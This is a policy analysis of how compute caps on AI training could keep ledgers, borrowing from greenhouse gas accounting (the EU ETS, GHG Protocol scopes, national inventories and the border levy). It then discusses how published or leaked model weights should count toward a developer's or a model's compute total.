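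Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a compute limit whenever a model reaches a given performance with less compute than the previous best. Applied to national budgets, this would mean regular cuts, and states would have to negotiate each one. In MIRI's draft, the technical body can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. A schedule of automatic cuts agreed at the start would be easier to keep, though nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve.

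### The worked example

The table shows the national totals in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, with a budget of 5 units for each state. Next year, developer B uses 1 unit to train M1 further into M3. The last two rows assume that B trains M3 on chips it rents in X and that the territorial rule applies.

| State | Last year | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, by control | 3, legal | 15, illegal | 1, legal |
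| Y, by control | 0, legal | 0, legal | 1, legal |
| X, by territory, B rents there | 3, legal | 15, illegal | 2, legal |
| Y, by territory, B rents in X | 0, legal | 0, legal | 0, legal |

If A and C worked at a steady pace this year, X would use 1.25 units a month and reach its limit at the end of April. By then A would have used 4 units and C only 1. C would have to stop too, although its planned 3 units were legal under its own developer cap.

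If X could carry over the 2 units it left unused last year, it would have 7 this year and reach the limit in mid-June. Unlimited borrowing would make the full 15 units legal for now. X would then have used 19 units over the three years against a combined budget of 15, and to make up the excess it could use at most 1 unit in the fourth year.

Y's total next year is at most 1 unit under either rule. The compute that went into M1 still counts as X's, even though M3 starts from M1's weights.

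## Greenhouse gas accounts as a model for compute ledgers

A's post-training of M1 counts toward a run, a lineage, a developer and a state at the same time. Governments and companies have kept overlapping greenhouse gas accounts like this for about twenty years. One tonne of carbon dioxide from a steelworks can appear in the accounts of the works, its owner and the owner's customers, in the footprint of a car made from the steel, and in the national inventory. Each level has its own rules and roughly corresponds to one of the units a compute cap could count.

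| Level | What the account covers | Nearest compute unit |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Gas released at one site in a year | A data centre's year, or one run |
| Company | Gas from everything the company owns or controls | A developer |
| Product | Gas released in making, using and disposing of one product | A lineage |
| Nation | Gas released on a country's territory in a year | A state's year |

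### Installations in the EU Emissions Trading System

The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) caps the yearly emissions of sites such as power stations, steelworks and cement plants. Agence Europe puts their number at about 10,000. Each allowance is a permit to emit one tonne, and the number issued sets the cap. Sites that mainly burn fuel are covered if their capacity exceeds 20 megawatts, according to European Commission (2022) guidance for operators.

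The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* describes a yearly compliance cycle. The operator needs a permit and an approved monitoring plan before the year begins. After the year ends, an accredited verifier checks the emissions report, which is due by 31 March, and by 30 September the operator must surrender one allowance for every tonne emitted. An operator that falls short pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne not covered, and the authorities publish its name. In Ireland, operators whose verifiers find unresolved errors must also file an improvement report by 30 June, according to the country's Environmental Protection Agency.

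Most operators calculate their emissions instead of measuring the gas in the chimney:

emissions = activity data × emission factor.

If a power station burns gas with an energy content of 10,000 terajoules (the activity data), and each terajoule releases 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide (the emission factor), its emissions are 561,000 tonnes, before any adjustment for carbon that does not burn. The token method for estimating training compute has the same form, with the number of tokens as the activity data and the FLOP per token as the emission factor.

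The hardware method is less like calculating emissions from gas, because the carbon in a terajoule of gas hardly varies, while the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve depends on the software. The ETS can therefore require its largest installations to measure their fuel to within 1.5%, unless that would be unreasonably expensive, whereas the Commission tolerates a 30% error in compute estimates. ETS records still need correcting after twenty years. In 2025 the European Environment Agency (2025) deleted duplicate installations from its ETS data and published two unscheduled updates because the July dataset was incomplete.

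To decide whether a site exceeds the ETS threshold of 20 megawatts, the regulator adds the capacity of its boilers and engines but ignores any below 3 megawatts. Seven boilers of 2.9 megawatts each therefore leave a site outside the scheme, although together they exceed the threshold. Once larger units bring a site in, the emissions of the small ones normally count too. A compute regulator could likewise ignore small experiments when deciding whether a developer has to keep a ledger, then count all of them once it does.

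A data centre resembles an installation more than a training run does, because it stays in one place and has an operator, a power supply and a yearly total. But that total combines many customers' jobs, including some that serve users rather than train models, so a regulator would still have to assign the compute to developers or models. Training runs also need a faster accounting cycle. An operator that emits a tonne on 1 January has almost 21 months, until 30 September of the following year, to surrender an allowance, while a forbidden training run could finish in little more than a day.

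### Companies under the GHG Protocol

The main rulebook for companies is the Corporate Standard of the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a partnership between the World Resources Institute and the business association WBCSD. The current edition dates from 2004. In July 2026 GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would combine its company standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), with a public consultation in 2027. The carbon-accounting firm Terrascope reports that GHG Protocol and ISO aim to publish the combined standards at the end of 2028 and that the existing ones apply until then.

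A company first decides which operations to include in its account. Under the equity share approach, it counts emissions in proportion to its ownership. Under financial control, it counts all emissions from operations whose policies it can direct for its own economic benefit, and a share from those it controls jointly with partners. Under operational control, it counts all emissions from the operations it runs and none from the others.

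The 2004 standard uses an invented chemicals group, Holland Industries, as an example. Holland owns 83% of a subsidiary that owns half of a joint venture, which the other partner runs. Holland counts 41.5% of the venture's emissions by equity share, 50% by financial control and none by operational control. If the venture were an AI laboratory that used 12 units of 10²⁵ FLOP this year, Holland's share would be 4.98, 6 or 0 units respectively. Only the financial control approach would put Holland over a limit of 5 units.

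When partners choose different approaches, their combined accounts can also come out too high or too low. Suppose two equal partners use 12 units on a joint project that one of them operates. If the operator uses operational control and the other partner uses equity share, their accounts total 12 + 6 = 18 units. If they swap approaches, the accounts total only 6. The 2004 standard accepts double counting in voluntary reports, provided companies disclose their approach, but not in trading schemes. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* (2023) points out that the freedom to choose an approach dates from a time when companies used the figures mainly for their own management. Under a compute cap, the regulator would have to choose one approach for everyone.

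GHG Protocol's draft *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) would drop equity share, which in 2023 was used by only 2% of the companies that published emissions through the disclosure organisation CDP. The draft recommends financial control, defined by which businesses a company consolidates in its financial statements, and keeps operational control as an option. Financial control would suit compute badly. Under the 2004 rules, a company using it counts leased equipment only if its balance sheet treats the equipment as its own, so a developer that rents its chips could leave out most of its training. Operational control would work better, provided the operator is defined as whoever runs the training job, not whoever runs the data centre.

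The standard then sorts emissions into three scopes:

- Scope 1 covers direct emissions, from sources that the company owns or controls. The compute equivalent is a job on a developer's own chips.
- Scope 2 covers the generation of electricity that the company buys and uses. Compute rented from a cloud provider is similar, since the customer consumes something that another company's machines produce.
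- Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, including those from making purchased materials and from customers' use of the company's products. A teacher model that a supplier trained belongs here.

The designers of scopes 1 and 2 wanted to keep two companies from counting the same emissions in the same scope. A developer cap could therefore add scopes 1 and 2 for companies that only use compute. But adding them across cloud providers and their customers would count rented compute twice, unless providers excluded the compute they rent out from their direct entries.

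Companies track their emissions against a base year, and the standard also requires them to recalculate that year's emissions after certain changes. According to Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2025), these include significant mergers, acquisitions, sales of businesses and outsourcing, as well as better data and the discovery of large errors.

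In one of the standard's examples, a company called Beta has three units that each emit 25 tonnes in the base year, or 75 in total. Each unit's emissions grow to 30 tonnes, and Beta then sells one unit, leaving 60. Its emissions appear to have fallen by 15 tonnes. Removing the sold unit from the base year lowers that total to 50, which shows that the emissions of the remaining units rose by 10.

A compute cap set as a share of past use would need the same rule. If every developer had to cut its compute by 20% from a base year, Beta, with a base of 75 units, could meet its limit of 60 by selling one of its three divisions, even if the other two grew by a fifth. With the base recalculated, its limit would be 40. A purchase raises the buyer's base, but only by what the purchased business emitted in the base year, so a business founded after that year brings no allowance. An absolute yearly cap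 needs no recalculation and could follow financial accounts, which count acquisitions and disposals only from the date they happen (KPMG 2025).

### One tonne in several accounts

The 2004 standard also traces 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide through a sale of electricity. Company A generates 100 megawatt-hours and sells them to a trader, B, which sells them to a utility, C. C loses 5 megawatt-hours in its wires, and D uses the other 95.

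| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, generator | 20 | | | |
| B, trader | | | | 20 |
| C, utility | | 1 | 19 | |
| D, end user | | 19 | 1 | |
| Sum | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The entries add up to 80 tonnes, four times what entered the air, although each column is correct on its own. Compute can pass along a similar chain, from an owner of chips through a broker and a cloud company to a developer. A regulator could use the same columns to stop all four from claiming the same FLOP, or all four from disclaiming it.

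Scope 3 fits this chain neatly because the chain is short. In general, many companies report the same emissions as their own scope 3, as Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Myth busting* explains. If a steelworks emits one tonne, a maker of car parts, a carmaker and a leasing company can each include it in scope 3, so the four companies' accounts add up to four tonnes. If the carmaker then buys the parts maker, their two entries become one and the total falls to three, although the steelworks emits as much as before.

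Greenhouse gas accounts deliberately count the same emissions more than once, to show each company which emissions it could influence. The logistics company DHL reported 7,265 tonnes of direct emissions for its Nordic express business and 327,634 tonnes in scope 3, almost all from outsourced transport. Counting its carriers' emissions let DHL compare the carriers and choose between them. The consultancy Quantis describes the same overlap in targets, where a supplier's reduction can count as progress for both the processor and the retailer that buy from it. This overlap is harmless if the purpose is to encourage companies to cooperate, but a regulator who added up the companies' reductions would overstate the total.

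Lineage ledgers overlap in the same way. When weight and data descent are counted in full, the ledgers of T, M0, M1 and M2 are 3, 2, 6 and 7 units, which add up to 18, although the chips performed only 7. Each ledger is still correct for comparing one model with one limit. For a national total, the regulator must add up only the compute newly used for each model, so a register needs a separate field for it.

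Accounts can also mix different years. Scope 3 combines annual and lifetime figures, since a company reports a product's lifetime emissions in the year of the sale. M1's ledger likewise includes T's 3 units from last year, so adding that ledger to this year's national total would count last year's training again.

### Products and their cut-off rules

A life-cycle footprint adds up the emissions from a product's raw materials, manufacture, transport, use and disposal. The main international standard, ISO 14067, dates from 2018, and ISO's partnership with the GHG Protocol also covers product accounting. Tracing every input to its source is impractical, so the rules let analysts omit minor ones. The European standard for construction products, EN 15804, allows them to omit an input if data are missing and it makes up less than 1% of the mass and energy going into a process. Omitted inputs may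 total at most 5% of the mass and energy of a life-cycle stage.

A cut-off based on mass can exclude important inputs. Gold makes up a few hundredths of a percent of a phone's weight but a much larger share of its footprint, so life-cycle standards also include environmental significance as a criterion. In a lineage ledger, a cut-off based on share of text would likewise omit a thousand valuable examples from a strong teacher model, while one based on the teacher's compute would keep them.

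Percentages also compound. Suppose ten models descend from one another, each takes 1 unit, and each developer may leave out 5% of its total. If every developer starts from its predecessor's reported total, the last one reports

0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 7.6 units

instead of 10. If the 5% applies only to the compute added at each step, and inherited figures pass on unchanged, the total is 9.5. Company accounts are moving towards numerical limits of this kind. The GHG Protocol's drafts would permit exclusions of up to 1% each for scopes 1 and 2, and the draft wording that Terrascope quotes requires companies to report at least 95% of the scope 3 emissions that the standard covers.

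When metal is recycled, greenhouse gas accountants have to decide which products carry the emissions from its original production, and compute rules face a similar question when developers reuse data or weights. One common method assigns all of those emissions to the first product and none to later ones. Casper and colleagues' exemption for openly available resources works the same way. Other methods split the emissions between the first and later products, but they need an estimate of how often someone will reuse the metal. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for data or weights, which don't wear out.

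### Nations and their territory

Countries compile their greenhouse gas inventories with guidelines that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) issued in 2006 and refined in 2019. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules require countries to use the 2006 guidelines and call for a report every two years. An inventory covers emissions from a country's territory and from offshore areas under its jurisdiction. Emissions from road vehicles count toward the country where the fuel is sold, even if the driver then crosses a border.

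Countries report emissions from international shipping and aviation fuel separately and exclude them from their national totals. These emissions make up roughly 3% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and two United Nations agencies handle them. Territorial accounts thus leave out activities that belong to no territory. Compute has fewer such cases, though a data centre on a ship or a satellite would be one.

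When one country sells another an emission reduction that counts toward the buyer's climate target, the Paris Agreement rules require a "corresponding adjustment". The seller adds the amount to its balance and the buyer subtracts it. If the seller emits 90 tonnes, the buyer emits 110 and they trade 10, both report 100 and the total stays at 200. The same adjustment would work for training on rented chips abroad. If B trains M3 on chips in X and Y agrees to take responsibility for the training, X subtracts 1 unit and Y adds 1. Without matching entries, both states might count the unit, or neither might.

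National inventories are also useful because countries can check them by comparing two calculations. One adds up the fuel burned in each sector. The other starts from fuel production, adds imports, subtracts exports and adjusts for stocks. A large gap between the two means that one has left something out. According to the 2004 company standard, national inventories usually come from national economic data, not from adding up company reports.

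Inspectors could check a state's compute total the same way. They would compare the jobs that developers declare with a similar balance for chips, adding those made or imported and subtracting those exported or retired. The comparison is looser than for fuel, because a chip may sit idle.

### A cap set before anyone had measured

The first phase of the ETS ran from 2005 to 2007. Governments lacked verified emissions for individual sites, so they based the number of allowances on estimates, some of them from companies that stood to gain from high figures. The first verified reports came out in spring 2006. Over 2005 and 2006, emissions were about 3% below the allowances issued. The price of an allowance, around €30 in April 2006, roughly halved within weeks. By the end of 2007 it was close to zero, since operators could not carry leftover allowances into the second phase.

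Compute estimates are much less certain than the emissions estimates that misled European governments. Epoch AI's low estimate for Google DeepMind's chips is about 36% below its median. If a regulator ordered a cut to 20% below the median and the low estimate were correct, Google DeepMind could expand by 26% and still comply.

A cap set in proportion to past use should be preceded by a period of reporting. The base year should already be over when negotiations begin, so that developers can't inflate their use that year. Cloud providers' billing records make this feasible, because they show past use whether or not anyone planned a cap at the time. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP needs no baseline because it is based on a judgement about danger.

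The ETS survived its poor start. A legal summary on Mondaq reports that the covered sectors cut their emissions by more than half between 2005 and 2025, although renewable energy subsidies and slow industrial growth also contributed.

### Production that moves, and the border levy

A limit in one place gives companies a reason to produce elsewhere, a problem known in climate policy as carbon leakage. The EU's main defence has been to give exposed industries free allowances, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)538* (2024) lists 63 sectors and sub-sectors for 2021 to 2030, which account for about 94% of the scheme's industrial emissions. The number of free allowances depends on a benchmark set by the most efficient tenth of installations, so companies still gain by emitting less.

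Most studies of the scheme's early years found little relocation, but cheap and free allowances had weakened companies' incentive to move. Training could move more easily than steelmaking, since a developer needs only to rent chips abroad and transfer the weights home. Free allowances would not prevent this. They compensate a company for the price of emitting, whereas a developer under a hard limit wants to train more than the limit permits, whatever the price.

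The EU's newer answer is a levy at its border, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which applies to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report the emissions embedded in their goods, which suggests that the designers learned from the first phase of the ETS. Since January 2026 importers have owed certificates for those emissions, at a price tied to that of EU allowances. They can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin. When they lack verified figures, they have to use default values.

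Embedded emissions include those of the main inputs:

embedded emissions per tonne = (the factory's own emissions + Σ mass of each input × its embedded emissions per tonne) ÷ tonnes produced.

If a factory emits 300 tonnes while turning 1,100 tonnes of steel into 1,000 tonnes of bolts, and each tonne of steel carries 2 tonnes of emissions, then each tonne of bolts carries (300 + 2,200) ÷ 1,000 = 2.5 tonnes. The bolts inherit the steel's emissions, as a model inherits compute in a lineage ledger. Dividing by mass works for goods because a tonne of steel can go into only one batch of bolts, whereas the teacher model T can train any number of students without being used up.

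Three features of the levy would suit models trained abroad. A state could require a verified ledger before a foreign model goes on sale. It could assign a high default figure to any model without a ledger. And it could waive the charge if another state has already counted the training within its own budget. The waiver would prevent double counting. If a model took 4 units to train and five importing states each counted it against their own budgets, they would use up 20 units of allowance for 4 units of training.

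A border duty would be harder to apply to models than to steel. Steel has to pass through customs, but a customer in Y can use a model that runs entirely in X. The state would have to put the duty on the company offering the service, much as the AI Act covers foreign developers that sell in the EU. Even then, the duty would reach only the models that a developer sells abroad. A developer can offer a compliant model there while using a much larger one for its own research, just as an exporter can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

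### Additive harm and concentrated capability

Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne contributes equally to warming wherever it comes from. Ten factories that emit one tonne each cause as much warming as one factory that emits ten. If source i emits e(i), the sources' combined contribution to warming depends only on the total, Σ e(i).

Unlike the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide, the effect of a unit of training compute depends on how it is used. Suppose a state uses 5 units to train either one model or ten separate models with 0.5 units each. Under the scaling law behind Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule, training one model with ten times the compute reduces prediction error by about 29% (10^(−0.15) ≈ 0.71). Training the small model ten times and keeping the best result reduces it by about 1.5%, if error varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1%. Both choices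 add 5 units to the national total. A cap meant to prevent dangerous models therefore has to count the compute that went into each model, which a national total doesn't show.

Allowance trading works for greenhouse gases but would fail for training compute, because it matters how much compute goes into a single model. When a cement company sells an allowance to a power station, the atmosphere is no worse off. But if ten developers with 5 units each could trade, nine might sell everything to the tenth, which could then use 50 units on a single run the size of Grok 4's. The total would be unchanged, but the run would produce the kind of model that the cap was meant to prevent.

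*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable "AI Allowances", which companies could save or sell. But its cap applies to the FLOP used to run models, and it aims to reward efficiency and reduce AI's environmental impact. Electricity use and emissions should be added up, so trading suits that aim much better than it would suit a limit on dangerous training. The paper also distinguishes caps from credit programmes, which give each company a baseline without limiting the total. A cap on each developer also leaves the total unlimited.

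Pollutants that do local damage are a closer parallel for compute than carbon dioxide is. When the United States began trading sulphur dioxide allowances in the 1990s, it kept its limits on local air pollution, and power stations could not exceed them by buying allowances. A compute market would need a similar limit on each run or lineage, however many allowances a developer held.

Random errors also matter less in a greenhouse gas inventory than in a ledger for one model's lineage. If 10,000 equal installations each misreport by 5% at random, most of the errors cancel, and the total is off by only about 0.05% (5% ÷ √10,000). A yearly total for a state with many developers gets some of this benefit, but a limit on one lineage gets none, because another company's overestimate can't offset an underestimate in M1's ledger. Missing sources are a bigger problem than random errors. An inventory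 that overlooks 1.5% of emissions understates the harm by 1.5%, but the same share of overlooked chips could all work on one dangerous run.

A developer also cannot undo excess computation. An operator that emits too much still owes the missing allowances after paying the penalty, and when it hands them over, other emitters have fewer to use. The Commission's proposal of July 2026 would go further by letting up to 250 million tonnes of permanent carbon removals raise the cap. Computation has no equivalent of removal, because even if a developer deletes a model's weights, its researchers keep what they learned and the model's outputs may already have been used to train other models.

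### What can still be borrowed

The greenhouse gas accounting rules that carry over to compute are mostly those for keeping honest records. Advance approval of a monitoring plan, independent verifiers, matching entries for cross-border work and a second estimate from the supply side all help establish how much compute someone used, whether the regulator then adds up the figures or looks for the largest. If the cap applies to a single run, the regulator has to approve the training itself, not just the method of measuring it, because a verified report in March would come after the model was trained.

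The boundary rules of greenhouse gas accounting also carry over to compute ledgers, but with less room for choice. A compute ledger should keep the full separation of direct, purchased and inherited quantities. It should not let companies choose whether to set their boundaries by ownership or control, or use cut-offs based on an input's size.

The ETS's falling cap is also worth copying, but a compute cap would need to fall much faster. The number of ETS allowances falls each year by a fixed share of a baseline quantity, 4.3% from 2024 to 2027 and 4.4% from 2028 to 2030. If a compute cap fell by 4.4% in a year while algorithms became three times as efficient, developers could still achieve about 2.9 times as much as before (0.956 × 3).

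Lawmakers can also relax a schedule written into law when it becomes burdensome. The same July 2026 proposal from the European Commission would slow the yearly reduction to 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036. Agence Europe calculates that industrial sites would then reach almost complete decarbonisation around 2048 instead of 2039.

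## What happens to the ledger when weights are published

When A publishes M1, anyone can copy the weights and train them further. Next year B does so, using 1 unit of compute (10²⁵ FLOP) to turn M1 into M3. Whether M1's ledger freezes on release, transfers to B or resets to zero is more than one question.

A freeze concerns the original developer. It means that A doesn't have to count what others add to M1 after release. Transfer and reset concern the next developer. Under a transfer, B starts with everything already in M1's ledger, and under a reset B starts with nothing. A freeze can therefore go with either. If b is M1's total at release and a(i) is the compute that developer i adds later, then

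A's total for M1 = b + k × Σ a(i), where the sum runs over every other developer i,

total for developer i's model = t × b + a(i).

Two parameters determine what happens to the ledger when developer A publishes a model's weights. The first, k, is the share of other people's later training on those weights that counts against A. If k = 0, A's ledger is frozen with respect to that training, and if k = 1, A is charged for all of it. The second, t, is the share of the existing balance that passes to anyone who trains the weights further. If t = 1, they inherit the full balance, and if t = 0, they start from zero. The freeze covers only other people's training, so A's own work on M2 still counts.

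### Charging the publisher for later training

The case for a freeze is that A cannot see or stop what others do with the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls release irreversible for this reason. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that open models often go through many stages of modification in several jurisdictions.

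Without a freeze, a model's total would also depend on how much others modified it. The 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face would add 0.8 units to the original's ledger if each took 10²⁰ FLOP. A rival could deliberately use up A's allowance this way.

A freeze is weak because it ignores consequences A can foresee. A's total is the same whether it keeps M1 private or gives it to thousands of developers. A one-time addition to a model's total at release would correct this without making A responsible for what strangers do with the model. The addition could be 15%, the threshold at which Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning. Under a limit of 5, A could then publish only models with totals up to about 4.35, and it could work that out before releasing anything.

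### The next developer's starting balance

Transfer gives M2 and M3 matching ledgers, as it should, because they start from the same file and receive the same amount of further training, whoever does it. Some evidence also suggests that the starting model matters more than the training that follows. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* supports this, as does a 2024 result by Zhang and colleagues, cited in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which error after fine-tuning fell far more steeply with model size than with the number of training examples.

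The rule is hard on small users, though. If a published model's total is exactly 5, a hospital that adapts it with 0.00001 units (10²⁰ FLOP) breaks the cap. Probably nobody would notice, since 16 H100s can do that much work in under two hours at the speed MIRI assumes. Transfer therefore needs a small exemption, if only because the regulator could not enforce the rule without one. Transfer also needs a figure for b, which many published models lack.

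The argument for Reset is that M1's weights are already public, so forbidding B to train M1 further would not take the model away from anyone. B's only contribution is the compute it uses for that further training. The regulator can get that figure from B's own records and does not need M1's history.

If publication resets the count to zero, the public starting point rises with every release. B can add 5 units to M1 and publish the result, C can add another 5 and publish again, and after ten such steps the public has a model with 50 units of training beyond M1's. A reset can also turn an illegal model into a legal starting point. M1's total is 6 when the teacher T counts, so A broke the cap by making it, but once A publishes the weights, every other developer may build on them with a count that starts at zero.

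### How much further training adds to open models

The choice between the two rules depends partly on how much of a model's ability comes from the published base and how much from later work. Adding a narrow skill takes very little further compute. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help* (2026) adapted Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models to clinical use. A model with 0.5 billion weights reached its full relative gain after about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and one with 7 billion weights needed about 10²⁰, a thousandth of the 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's draft agreement allows for post-training.

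Models of every size in that study improved within a similar number of tokens, so the compute needed should grow roughly with the number of active weights. On that assumption, a model with 200 billion active weights would need about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, well inside the limit. This estimate extrapolates a long way from small models and a single field.

The effect of further training on general ability is less predictable. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Mistral and two Qwen models stayed level or lost less than 2 points, while Gemma-2-2B and two small Llama models gained 5 to 9. The comparison covers only eight small model families, and its scores have an error of about 1.2 points. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* explains that post-training has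 no single scaling law because the result depends on several factors, including the size of the base model and the amount of data. A fixed FLOP limit on further training therefore does not set a fixed limit on improvement.

Heavy further training can take an open model close to the frontier in one field. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor continued pre-training on a mixture of data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Cursor's later model, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint. The table gives Cursor's reported percentages of tasks solved.

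| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

Composer 2.5 comes within a point of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on both tests. The jump is larger on Cursor's own benchmark, built from its engineers' work, where Kimi K2.5 scores 36.0 and Composer 2 scores 61.3. Some of the improvement probably comes from the software used to run the models. Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's score, and Cursor calls the two models similar on that test. The gain on Terminal-Bench is about 11 points even against Moonshot's figure.

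*Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (eWeek, 2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base, Kimi K2.5. Cursor therefore added about three times what Moonshot had used. For Composer 2.5, the company puts the added share at 85%, or 5.7 times the base. These are the company's own figures, but they imply far more added training than MIRI's draft would permit. Three times the base would stay under the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP only if Kimi K2.5 had taken less than about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a ninetieth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

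Resetting the ledger when weights are published causes the largest error when the new developer adds the least training. A reset would leave out a quarter of Composer 2's ledger, but almost all of the ledger for a lightly adapted clinical model.

How much it matters also depends on how good the published models are. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. The post also warns that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often use open models through outside providers whose versions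 perform worse.

Even on the larger estimates of the gap between open and closed models, a reset gives every developer a starting point that doesn't count toward the cap and is less than a year or so behind the frontier. The gap could also close under a cap, since closed models would stop pulling ahead while developers continued to publish.

### The exemption for open resources

Casper and colleagues give two reasons for exempting openly available resources. Records of where open models and datasets came from are often inconsistent, and these resources already provide a "zero-effort capability floor", a level of ability that anyone can have without doing any work. Under this exemption, once a base model's weights are published, the compute used to train it no longer counts toward models built from it.

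The exception for anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so is meant to stop developers from publishing a half-finished component, such as a pre-trained base, to remove it from their own count.

Suppose A pre-trains a base with 5 units, publishes it, waits six months and adds 5 more. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI cites, the base is by then equivalent to about 2.9 of the newer units. A ends up with the equivalent of about 7.9 newer units but a ledger of 5. Without a cap, the risk of rivals moving ahead would deter A from waiting. A cap weakens that deterrent because it slows the rivals too.

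The exception has other gaps. The six months are counted back from the day development of the new model begins, but Casper and colleagues do not say what marks that day, so a developer might spend the wait on experiments for the new model. The exception also applies only to a developer's own releases. Formal partners count as one developer, so they could not pass a model back and forth in public, but two companies with no agreement could each publish a base model and immediately build on the other's.

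The words "free" and "partnership" are hard to apply to Composer 2. Moonshot said in a public statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a hosting company "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". If that made Cursor and Moonshot one developer, Kimi K2.5's training compute would count in full. It probably doesn't, since Moonshot seems to have supplied a finished model rather than helped develop the new one. But Casper and colleagues also count what a developer buys, so if money changed hands, Cursor might have to count a base model that anyone else could download and exclude. A regulator would do better to ask whether the weights were public than what one user paid for them.

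Casper and colleagues do not settle how to treat an open model that was already over a threshold before someone developed it further. They mention a separate, lower threshold for such work, as in California's vetoed SB 1047, because modest further development can substantially change what a highly capable model can do.

### Models from before the agreement

MIRI's draft agreement is stricter. The weights of many strong models will be public when the agreement begins, and Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody can prevent people from using them. Large modifications are easier to prevent because they need many chips, and the agreement puts large groups of chips under inspection. The draft therefore leaves old models in use but limits their further training to 10²³ FLOP.

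In the formula, the next developer starts at zero, as under a reset, but its limit is a tenth of the one for new models. The rule applies whether or not the old model's developer published that model. It also doesn't require knowing b, which is a considerable advantage because public data allow confident compute estimates for only some models, as Scher and colleagues note.

The limit is 10²³ FLOP for every old model, so it allows 10% more training on a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP and 0.1% more on one that took 10²⁶. That suits a rule meant to preserve existing uses. But the larger model is probably more capable, and it may need only a little further training to learn a dangerous skill. MIRI wants to keep capabilities below today's frontier, yet its draft lets the owners of today's frontier models improve them a little. MIRI presumably does not expect a run of 10²³ FLOP to produce superintelligence.

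The limit also does little about misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Most of that work would barely show up in a compute ledger.

Developers will rush to finish their largest models before the cut-off date unless that date has already passed when negotiators announce it. A base year for budgets has the same weakness.

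A fixed date is still a better dividing line than a rolling six-month period. Models published before the cap have poor records and form a floor that no rule can lower, so the reasons for the exemption apply to them. A model trained under the cap has a known total in the register, and the public floor will rise only if the rules allow it. The sensible combination is a reset with a small allowance for models older than the cap, and a transfer for every later one. A developer could then no longer remove a base model from its count by publishing it.

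### Hard cases

Suppose independent groups adapt a model in turn, each adding 14% to the compute of the model it received and publishing the result. A rule that ignores additions below 15% would count none of this work. Starting from M1's 2.5 units by weight descent, the sixth group's model has 2.5 × 1.14⁶ ≈ 5.5 units behind it, which is over the limit. A clause that joins companies acting together would not apply, because the groups are strangers. The allowance therefore has to belong to the model instead of the developer, and each entry has to state how much of it earlier groups have used. That works for groups that file entries, but many people who adapt open models will not file them.

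**Leaked or stolen weights.** A should not count a thief's training, because A did not choose to release the model. The thief should inherit the full balance, or stealing a model would use less of the thief's cap than training one. Once copies are everywhere, a leaked model is part of the floor just as a published one is. But if the ledger treated them the same way, A could benefit from its own poor security, since its base would drop out of its count, and a regulator would have trouble telling a leak from a deliberate release. Transferring the balance avoids this, because it stays with the weights however they became public. For someone who downloads the weights in good faith, the charge could start when the register lists the leaked model's hash.

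**A published model of unknown compute.** Epoch AI's database shows how weak the figures can be. For GLM-4, a Chinese model from 2024, Epoch AI found a statement that pre-training used ten trillion tokens but nothing about the number of weights. It adopted an unsourced guess of 200 billion, which gives

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the true number were 100 billion, the result would be half as large. Published weights remove this uncertainty, because anyone can count them. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at each step, so its pre-training would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP only if it used more than about 52 trillion tokens. As with an undisclosed teacher, a regulator could set a default and let the publisher prove a lower figure. The default here would be based on the weights and the largest plausible number of tokens. Post-training and data generation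 would still need separate estimates.

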